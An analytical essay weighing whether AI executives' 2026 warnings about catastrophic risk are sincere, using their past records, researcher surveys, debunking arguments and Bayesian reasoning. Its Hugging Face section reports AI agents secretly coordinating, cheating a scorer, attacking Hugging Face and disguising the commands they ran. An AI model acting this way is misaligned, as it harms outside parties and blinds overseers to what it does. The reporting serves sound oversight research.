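The leaders of AI companies have more at stake in a warning than most campaigners do, because they have products to sell, investors to attract and regulators to influence. Outsiders also can't inspect most of what these leaders know. In September 2026, several of them said that AI was becoming too dangerous to develop at full speed. Critics replied that the warnings were suspiciously convenient for the companies.

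### The warnings and the replies

Milder warnings had come first. In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist went further on 6 September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

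Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that two senior researchers still at the company backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks added that employees were generally more worried the more senior they were.

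In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that weekend, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as Veiga reported.

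The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop" (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS that the people spreading such fears "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but admitted that he didn't know what the reasons were (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*). The White House later softened its position. By November it had issued an accord that favoured steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

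### What the critics allege

The simplest accusation is that the warnings are advertising. Serazio (2026) observes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public, and that investors will pay more for a technology they think is enormously powerful. They would expect an AI that can wipe out civilisation to be capable of routine office work, such as answering emails.

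Other critics say the warnings draw attention away from harms that already exist. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction pushes aside problems such as the use of AI in war. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) makes the same complaint. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign in their experiments that extinction headlines distract readers, but an executive could still hope that they would.

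The remaining charge concerns regulation, and the critics who make it disagree about what the companies want. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei wants the government to require the testing that Anthropic already does, which would burden its rivals. Huang thinks the companies want relief from laws that already apply to them.

These charges could all be true even if the leaders believe their warnings, because a company can profit from a warning that its chief executive fully believes. Serazio says the warnings work as a sales pitch "intentional or not", and Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine. Few of the critics have offered evidence that any leader privately thinks the danger is smaller than he says.

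In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, calls all three charges "clearly false". He argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". His argument works well against claims of a conspiracy by people who privately think AI is safe, but much less well against Serazio and Karpf, who don't allege one.

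### What the leaders said earlier

Amodei and Altman both left records of what they thought about AI before they ran AI companies.

| Date | Person | Record | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Amodei | Took part in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about AI safety strategy, which fills 62 pages | Not working in technology |
| February 2015 | Altman | Wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Head of Y Combinator, which invests in startups |
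| June 2016 | Amodei | Co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Researcher at Google |
| July 2017 | Amodei | Said in a podcast interview that he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations would cooperate | Safety researcher at OpenAI |

Altman wrote his blog post ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. In a second post, he called on governments to regulate superhuman AI and thanked Amodei in particular for commenting on drafts, so the two men's early views were not independent. But neither man was selling an AI model at the time.

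The records show early concern, but not how strong it was. Someone can spend a day debating how to prevent a disaster that he thinks is unlikely. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) dealt with accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, and said that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. Amodei was working on AI safety by the time of the 2017 interview, so he already had a modest professional interest in people taking it seriously.

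Alexander goes too far when he says that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. Amodei's hope in 2017 that competitors could learn to cooperate closely resembles his plan in 2026, but his call for a slowdown is new. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Karpf points out that Anthropic has also moved into the lead since then, and a leading company has more to gain from a joint slowdown than one that is behind. Both the models and Anthropic's position changed in the same three years, so the timing doesn't show which change altered Amodei's view.

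A leader's long-held worry about AI also doesn't show that he believes a new estimate of the risk. Suppose an executive has put the risk at 10 percent since 2013, but tells the public it is 25 percent shortly before a share sale. His record would prove that he was sincerely worried, but he would still be exaggerating the risk.

### What they say in private

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. If he is right, they tell the public that the danger is smaller than they believe it is, rather than exaggerating it as is usually suspected. The engineer who feared a one-in-five chance that the dam would fail but said one in ten did the same.

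He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total, so he was in a position to know. But he named nobody, and a few frightened colleagues would be enough to give him that impression. VandeHei and Allen write that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly alarmed to Axios reporters over several months, but people who talk to reporters know they have an audience. Colleagues talking over lunch can feel pressure too. Anthropic recruits people who care about AI safety, and an employee there may find it easier to sound afraid than unconcerned.

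Marks's remark about senior employees is some evidence against the charge that the warnings are advertising. If executives had invented the danger to raise the share price, they would know it was false, and the believers would be junior staff. Marks describes the opposite pattern. However, he is an interested witness, and senior employees usually own the most shares.

Documents from the time are better evidence. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Amodei had hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In an early presentation, Hedley showed executives how the company might avert a "catastrophic" arms race by building a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. The audience was a handful of colleagues, and the proposal offered OpenAI no obvious commercial advantage. This is the best evidence that Amodei meant what he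 said about arms races, because he was working on the problem out of public view. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, kept asking how the proposal would help the company raise money and win. That account is one man's memory of an argument nine years earlier. Even if it is accurate, Brockman could have put winning first while believing that AI was dangerous.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded and later left, made some of Altman's private correspondence public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email is consistent with his blog post from that February. But Musk was already one of the best-known people warning about AI, and Altman wanted his support for a new lab, so the email is weak evidence that Altman was frightened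 too. In his complaint, Musk accuses Altman of preying on his fear of AI.

Another exhibit is a September 2017 email to Altman from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, written during a dispute over who would control the organization. Writing for himself and Brockman, Sutskever said they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" The email doesn't show that Altman doubted the danger, and both sides in a lawsuit choose exhibits that help them. But two people who worked with him every day could not tell what drove him, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring his motives from a few public statements.

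### Researchers with nothing to sell

Alexander argues that people without shares in an AI company are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. He says most of them were academics with no company affiliation. Over half put at least a 10 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

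The 2023 survey by Grace and her colleagues may overstate how many AI researchers are worried, because only about 15 percent of those contacted took part, and worried people may be more willing to answer questions about AI's dangers. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as others and made up half the replies, their true share would be a third. That would still be a large minority of the field, and far too many people for a plot by a few companies to explain.

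In the 2023 edition, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction also varied with the wording of the question, from 38 to 51 percent. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it did not reach 50 percent for every occupation until 2116, although the two achievements are similar. Answers this sensitive to wording are poor estimates of the danger, but they are better evidence for the narrower point that an informed person with no company to promote can honestly be worried.

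The survey doesn't support Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are *just as* concerned as insiders. Hubinger put the chance of everyone dying within ten years above 10 percent. The survey figure Alexander quotes also covers permanent disempowerment and has no ten-year limit, so a researcher could agree with it and still think Hubinger far too pessimistic.

Alexander also points to famous scientists and former employees. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, both began warning the public about it in 2023. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had only just left Google. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that figures like his own risk estimate amounted to a "wild guess". An imprecise estimate can still be sincere, and an honest forecaster with little evidence should say openly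 that they are guessing.

Some former employees gave up shares or risked losing them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He was probably not trying to raise the price of Anthropic shares, since he gave up a fortune in them. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned shares in OpenAI. His post also made him famous, with more than 150 million views according to Bloomberg, cited by Constantin.

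These witnesses are less independent than their number suggests. Paul Christiano, who said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, wrote the 2016 paper with Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, calls Christiano a longstanding believer in the danger. If a small group of friends persuaded one another years ago, ten of them agreeing today is not ten separate pieces of evidence, though it is still evidence that they mean what they say.

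### What they tell investors

Critics will also be able to compare the warnings with the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share offering. A company selling shares to the American public must describe the main risks in its prospectus, and investors can sue if it leaves out an important one.

Lawyers list risks such as lawsuits, earthquakes and the loss of key employees in a prospectus whether or not anyone expects them. When a chief executive has publicly said that AI could cause a catastrophe, they will want that risk mentioned too, even if he was bluffing. A general statement in Anthropic's filing that advanced AI could cause severe harm would therefore be weak evidence of what Amodei believes.

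Specific statements to investors would be harder to dismiss. If the company told them it would stop training a profitable model that failed certain tests, the promise could lower the share price, and investors could hold the company to it. If it told them that catastrophe was only a remote possibility, that would count against Amodei's sincerity, because he has told the public something very different.

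OpenAI has warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knows what role money will play once AI matches human abilities. The warning sounds like sincere belief in a radical future. It also makes the product seem impressive, as Serazio would predict, and protects the company from investors who expect a return.

### Building what they fear

Many people think the strongest evidence of insincerity is that the companies keep building AI. Karpf writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". In the week of Pachocki's essay, OpenAI reported that its AI agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Pachocki writes that the company directs its research towards self-improving AI because he thinks this is the only way to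 stay at the frontier.

An executive who sincerely believes that AI could cause a catastrophe can still have a reason to keep building it. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if her company stays in the race, and 22 percent if she leaves the field to less careful rivals. By her own estimates, she should stay. Amodei argues similarly that Anthropic can reduce the total risk compared with a world in which it didn't exist, and he writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Pachocki thinks that powerful AI will be needed to defend against other AI.

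The weak point is the difference between 20 and 22, which nobody can measure. If competition from her company makes everyone hurry, the figure for staying could be 24. An executive with a salary, a reputation and a large shareholding has a strong incentive to conclude that her presence makes the world safer. Altman used the same reasoning in his 2015 email about Google. The founders of several competing labs can't all be right that theirs is the careful one, even if they all believe it. An executive's decision to keep building is therefore weak evidence that she doubts the danger, but a good reason to suspect that she is deceiving herself about her company's part in it.

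Restraint that requires sacrifice would be better evidence of belief. An OpenAI spokeswoman said in September that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which is a real sacrifice if the pause was long enough to matter. But after several embarrassing break-ins, a company might pause whether or not it feared extinction. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points". Letting evaluators into the company, as he has done, is a much smaller sacrifice, and he presents a coordinated slowdown as a way for companies to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may make the plan more practical, but it also makes his proposal weak evidence of how worried he is. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that no single lab can risk slowing down alone,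 which may be true but also gives each lab an excuse not to try.

### Would the plot make sense?

Alexander's third argument is that trying to profit from frightening people would be stupid. The replies in September partly support him. The warnings put the companies at odds with a president who was promoting rapid AI development, while they were preparing to sell shares and wanted help from Washington.

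Huang's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the advertising theory. Nvidia makes the chips that run most advanced AI, and it has become the world's most valuable company by doing so. If warning of extinction were a good way to sell AI, Huang would have almost as much reason to do it as Altman. Instead, he complains that the warnings are "hurtful". This suggests that frightening the public may not help sell AI, unless Huang has overlooked its value as advertising.

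This argument is weaker against the charge about regulation, because rules for AI labs could help Anthropic without helping a chipmaker. It also assumes that companies choose strategies sensibly, but an executive could exaggerate and have it backfire. And a warning could help the company without anyone having planned it, as Serazio allows.

### One executive at a time

The evidence of sincerity is strongest for Amodei. He was discussing the danger in 2013, and in 2017 he worked on it at a company where some colleagues wanted to talk about money. He is very unlikely to think privately that AI is safe. There is less evidence about whether he believes particular claims, such as his forecast that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, and nobody has produced a private document in which he gives a lower or higher estimate. His proposals also suit Anthropic, as Karpf says.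 Amodei may examine a plan less critically when it is good for both humanity and his company, which would be motivated credulity rather than lying.

Altman is harder to judge. His 2015 blog post is strong evidence that he once took the danger seriously, but his message has varied since then. According to Hong, he argued that regulation would hinder AI companies before he adopted Amodei's language about slowing down. A sincere person could have changed his mind as the systems improved, particularly after his own company's agents attacked another firm. Someone who says whatever suits the occasion, like Frankfurt's bullshitter, would have shifted in the same way. Karpf trusts Amodei's sincerity but not Altman's or Musk's. However, distrust of a person's character is not evidence about what he believes on one subject.

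Musk was warning about AI in 2014, before OpenAI existed. In March 2023 he signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause, and that month he also incorporated xAI to compete with the existing labs. He may have feared AI and thought, as Altman had in 2015, that he should be the one to build it. A pause would also have given his new company time to catch up. Because he was starting a competitor when he signed, the letter is poor evidence of how urgent he thought the danger was, but his earlier warnings are still evidence that he saw a danger.

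There is no comparable early record for Pachocki, but his essay contains admissions that a salesman would normally avoid. For example, he reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on one of its main safety methods, which is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A vague warning that AI is terrifyingly powerful may help to sell it, but this admission probably doesn't.

### The people who say there is nothing to fear

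Huang has as much to gain from reassurance as any AI company has from alarm, since a slowdown could reduce Nvidia's chip sales. He rejects Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent because it is "not grounded on science", and Hinton would partly agree. But Huang also told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. This is narrower than saying that AI will never cause a catastrophe, and he accepts that safety concerns are legitimate. It is still a claim of certainty, and he offers no scientific support for it, which is the same fault he finds in Hinton's estimate.

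Huang's account of other people's motives has also changed quickly. On 10 September he described the fears as a way for the cybersecurity industry to find new business, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Less than two weeks later, he suggested that AI companies wanted relief from existing laws. He may believe both explanations. Nothing public shows that he is privately more worried than he says, so the case for calling him a liar is no stronger than the case for calling Amodei one. Both men have a financial interest in what they say, so that interest alone is not a reason to discredit only one of them.

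The people who replied for the government also had interests of their own. Michael oversees the Pentagon's adoption of AI and was fighting Anthropic in court, because the company had sought limits on military uses of its models and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain threat. At the conference where he dismissed Coxon's post, he also announced that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Yang Chen of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the calls to slow down, is a venture capitalist. Trump has tied his economic record to the growth of AI. None of them has explained what evidence would make him more worried.

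Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has the best claim to an independent sceptical view. Alexander mentions that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried, as if the company explained the opinion. But LeCun was dismissing fears of extinction years before he founded it, so by the test Alexander applies to Amodei, the company can't have created his view. In those years, though, he worked for Meta, which also had AI to promote, just as Amodei was already paid to work on safety when he gave his 2017 interview.

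## Whether proof of exaggeration discredits the risk claim

Suppose an AI company leader told the public that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 25 percent, and a lawsuit uncovered a letter she wrote to her sister the same day saying she thought it was 10 percent. Nobody has yet produced a private document like this about an AI company leader. The letter would prove that she exaggerated on purpose, but it would also show that she believed the risk was 10 percent, which is still frightening. Anyone who decided that AI must be safe because she lied would be drawing a conclusion that she doesn't accept herself.

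### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin when that origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her seat. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, just as her courage wouldn't make it right if she had taken it despite losing campaign donations. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of smoking bans, which some people attack because Nazi Germany had them. The evidence that smoking is harmful would be just as strong if the Nazi party had never existed.

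How a belief was formed does sometimes provide evidence about whether it is true. If someone with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat a few feet away in daylight, her belief that the cat is there is probably true. Klement points out that a bad origin is usually weaker evidence than a good one. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. Learning that a friend got a belief from one is a reason to ignore the friend's opinion, but not to believe the opposite. Believing the opposite would make sense only if the source were wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such sources are rare.

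A speaker's honesty matters most when she asks people to take her word for something. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes such testimony from argument. According to Thompson Rivers University's *Fallacies of relevance*, a defence lawyer who reveals that a witness cheated on her taxes commits no fallacy, because the jury has to decide whether to trust the witness. Listeners can examine an argument's premises and reasoning for themselves, however dishonest the speaker is.

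Most warnings about AI combine argument with testimony. Anyone can multiply Joe Carlsmith's four probabilities to get about 14 percent, and can check whether his conclusion follows from his premises. But a reader who accepts the four figures because Carlsmith chose them is relying on his testimony. Evidence that other people can check, such as a test they can repeat, depends least on the speaker.

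The complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms doesn't bear on the size of the danger. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, and the conclusion is only that such talk has a bad effect. They also find no evidence for one of the premises, that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, and think the success of ChatGPT explains the boom more simply. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Readers have good reason to keep that affiliation in mind, but they can check the reasoning without trusting him.

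### What a discredited warning was worth

Suppose other evidence gives a claim a 10 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 9. A trusted expert then warns that the claim is true. A listener thinks the expert had a 60 percent chance of giving this warning if the claim were true and a 20 percent chance if it were false. The warning is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true, so it triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25 percent.

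The listener then learns that the expert would have given the warning whatever she had found, because her job depended on it. The warning was equally likely whether the claim was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim's probability returns to 10 percent. It doesn't fall to zero, because the other evidence never depended on her.

Finally, the listener learns that she had hidden a reassuring test result, which was half as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. This halves the odds to 1 to 18.

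| What the listener knows | Likelihood ratio of the new item | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other evidence only | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A trusted expert warns | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| She would have warned regardless | 1, replacing the 3 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| She also hid a reassuring result | 0.5 | 1 to 18 | about 5% |

The last step lowers the estimate because of the test result. The listener would have reached the same 5 percent if a rival laboratory had published it.

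The example assumes that the expert had no influence on the listener's initial estimate of 10 percent. If that estimate came partly from her earlier papers, or from newspaper articles that quoted her, the listener has to remove their influence too. The example also assumes that she would have said the same thing regardless of the evidence, which is not true of many exaggerators. An expert who doubles every figure is dishonest but still informative, because a listener who learns of the habit can halve her figures.

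Having a motive doesn't prove that she would have warned regardless. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, describes a man at a school music contest who insists that Aksel played best and turns out to be Aksel's father. A stranger can reasonably discount his opinion. But if he is also a professional judge with training in resisting favouritism, the stranger no longer has good reason to assume that he is biased. Even so, suspicion alone can make a warning much weaker evidence. If the listener in the example thinks it equally likely that the expert was responding to evidence and that she would have warned regardless, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.33 and the probability from 25 percent to about 13 percent.

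In some cases the exaggeration is evidence against the claim. Someone with strong evidence can publish it, so a well-informed person who exaggerates may be doing so because the honest case is weak. This argument works well against the officials who wrote the British dossier on Iraq, since they had access to the secret intelligence and still complained that they lacked a "killer fact". It is less convincing when a speaker expects an honest warning to be ignored, as Truman's officials expected of Congress in 1947, because the speaker then has a reason to exaggerate real dangers too.

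### Beliefs that people would hold anyway

Philosophers have studied a more general version of this problem in their work on debunking arguments, which try to undermine a belief by revealing something about how people came to hold it. *Debunking Debunking* (Bourget and Mendelovici, 2023) gives the example of Carlos, who hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. Carlos then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. He no longer has a reason to think Bob is a good student, but he hasn't gained any evidence that Bob is a bad one.

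They distinguish undercutting a belief, which removes a reason for it, from rebutting it, which supplies a reason to think it false. On their account, a reason for a belief loses its force when the believer learns that it was no more likely to be present if the belief were true than if it were false. Bob, for example, would have got his A either way. This condition is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1, so the discredited expert's warning and Alice's grades fail as evidence for the same reason.

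Some philosophers focus instead on what caused a belief, and hold that people should give it up if they learn that nothing relevant to its truth explains why they have it. Bourget and Mendelovici object with the example of Gabby, in whom a random cosmic event caused a fixed belief that ripe Gala apples are red. She later saw many ripe Gala apples, all red, and then learned where the belief had come from. The cosmic event still explains why she has the belief, but seeing the apples gave her good grounds for it.

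A researcher who began worrying about AI because he loved science fiction could be in Gabby's position. The novels gave him no evidence, but he may have found some since. However, people are poor judges of whether they have found such evidence. In his essay *The Genetic Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that once people have an idea, they tend to find support for it everywhere. He advises them to be very suspicious if they still believe everything they learned from a source after discovering it was unreliable, but not to simply adopt the opposite view.

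Yudkowsky's essay uses the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who said he found the ring structure of benzene in a dream. The dream no longer matters because experiments have since confirmed the structure. When such clear evidence is missing, Yudkowsky thinks people need to consider the motives of those they learned from. Nobody has evidence that clear about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so proof that leading experts had exaggerated would weaken the case for a high risk estimate far more than Kekulé's dream weakens the case for benzene's ring structure.

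### When believers learned from one another

Some critics would like to debunk the AI safety community as a whole. Its members read the same books, attend the same meetings and often work together, so they may believe in the danger mainly because their friends do. Klement allows this kind of reply when someone argues that a belief must be true because so many people hold it, since pressure to conform may explain the agreement better. But he adds that the reply defeats only that argument and does not show that the belief is false.

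Discounting warnings can change the estimated probability of a risk considerably. Suppose the probability starts at 10 percent and three researchers each give a warning with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they reached their views independently, the odds rise to 27 to 9, or 75 percent. If the second and third were only repeating the first, the three warnings count as one and the probability is 25 percent. If, in addition, the first would have warned whether or not the risk was real, the probability stays at 10 percent. But if the third checked the data herself and would have reported reassuring results, her warning still counts and the probability is again 25 percent.

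A belief learned from other people can still be well founded. Nearly everyone who believes that benzene is a ring learned it from a teacher or a book, but some chemists did the experiments, and others would have noticed if the results had been wrong. A debunking argument applies to a whole community only if its members would have kept their belief whatever the evidence. Critics would need to show, for example, that members who raised doubts had to leave, or that reassuring results never changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

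For AI, the evidence on this is mixed. Close ties between Amodei, Christiano and others reduce the number of independent witnesses. But many of the researchers Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed work in universities, and some people who began outside the movement later became worried. Swoboda and colleagues also note that the academics, politicians and others who signed the 2023 statement on extinction do not share the interests of company executives. Sceptics form communities too. Superforecasters discuss their forecasts with one another, and engineers at a company that expects no catastrophe may find it awkward to predict one.

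The philosopher Katia Vavova observes that whether an influence on belief is irrelevant depends on the particular belief and the particular person. Working at an AI company may give someone a financial reason to believe that its models are safe, but it may also let her see how they behave. Outsiders therefore can't tell from her employment alone whether to trust her more or less.

### The Hugging Face investigation

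OpenAI did not find out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then let two staff members of the evaluator METR and one from the safety research group Redwood Research examine the agents' records, and the three published their findings on 26 August. People can assess much of this episode without deciding whether any executive is sincere.

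*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to break into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

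Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, mostly to find clues about how the scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests of the technique.

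Outsiders still have to take some of the evidence on trust. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, and let the investigators publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the agents involved. They could not rule out that the model had misled them.

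A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report argued that nobody should call it independent, since OpenAI could redact it and decides whether to invite the same people back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from allowing future investigations, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. That pressure would have made them gentler on OpenAI, so it is a reason to wonder what the report left out, but not to doubt its embarrassing findings. Some of the evidence also came from elsewhere. Hugging Face, the victim, reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. To check whether the records were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that their transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

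So the investigation is good evidence that current AI agents can cooperate on a large scale against their instructions and can interfere with the records people use to check on them. Both behaviours are steps in many accounts of how people could lose control of AI. Someone who thought such behaviour was science fiction should now take those accounts more seriously.

The agents were trying to pass a test. The investigators found no sign that the agents tampered to fool people rather than the scorer, and during the period they studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. Hugging Face shut them out. OpenAI had also excluded the questions that bear most directly on catastrophe, including whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

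Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Compared with the cheating that AI systems had done six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within about six months agents would be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which she thought could eventually give them control of it. Readers can examine the argument in her essay, but the 50 percent figure is her own impression. Proof that she had exaggerated it would not change the messages and transcripts.

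People can accept all the findings and still disagree about the danger. Suppose they agree that the incident was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent should raise it to about 18 percent, and someone who had put it at 0.1 percent should raise it to about 0.2 percent. A sceptic could also argue that the incident was about equally likely in both worlds, because agents given impossible tasks would look for ways to cheat in either.

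### The stolen climate emails

In November 2009 somebody hacked into servers at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit and published thousands of emails, as The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?* recounts. Critics picked out passages that seemed to show scientists conspiring to mislead the public. Several investigations, including one by the US Environmental Protection Agency, found nothing to support the charges, according to Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*. They also concluded that the emails did not undermine the finding that people are warming the planet.

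*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found that Americans had become significantly less likely to believe in climate change, less worried about it and less trusting of scientists. An earlier working paper with the same title attributes part of the change to the Climategate emails. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views, and Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming. Maibach (2011) found that Climategate also weakened belief in global warming among television weather forecasters, whom many Americans rely on for information about the climate.

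The effect on the wider public may have been small. In a June 2010 survey described by Stanford University, only about a third of Americans remembered hearing of the affair, and 71 percent of those could recall no details. So roughly one American in ten could recall anything specific about it. The United States also had a severe recession between 2008 and 2010, so the emails may not explain the whole decline in the surveys.

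The team carried out its second survey in December 2009 and January 2010, within weeks of the leak, so people were reacting to an accusation before investigators had established whether it was true. A listener could reasonably have trusted the scientists involved somewhat less then, and restored most of that trust after the investigations. Even if the charges had been true, she should still have accepted everyone else's evidence, and set aside only those scientists' word and any data that no one else had handled.

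Political differences in the response don't show which side reasoned well. Conservatives may have accepted a weak accusation because they disliked the conclusion, while others may have ignored it because they liked the conclusion. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw more self-interested bias in President Bush than students who supported it did. People also tend to see bias more readily in others than in themselves, which Ballantyne argues should make them slower to dismiss an opponent as biased.

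The climate case can't show how people would react to proof that AI experts had exaggerated, because the investigators cleared the climate scientists of the main charges. It does suggest that even an unfounded accusation can reduce trust in experts somewhat. It's unclear whether AI advocates have already lost trust by raising false alarms.

### Reassurance from people with something to sell

The same arithmetic applies to people who say there is nothing to fear. Suppose a listener again starts at 10 percent, and an engineer tells her that the danger isn't real. She thinks he is three times as likely to say this if he is right, so the odds fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 27, or about 4 percent. If she learns that he would have said it regardless, because his company needed to sell chips, she should return to 10 percent. If she also learns that he hid an alarming test result that was twice as likely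 if the danger were real, she should go up to about 18 percent.

In Ballantyne's first example, someone discounts researchers' reports about climate change because oil money has biased them. That is sensible, but it only removes the reassurance those reports offered. Temperature records showed that the planet was warming; proof that Exxon had misled newspaper readers did not. Exxon's own scientists had also produced some of the better forecasts.

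Yann LeCun and Jensen Huang both have a financial interest in AI, but that doesn't make AI more dangerous. Any technical reasons they give for their confidence deserve the same scrutiny as Carlsmith's. When they give no reasons, their confidence is testimony, and its value depends on whether they would have said something different if they had seen signs of danger.
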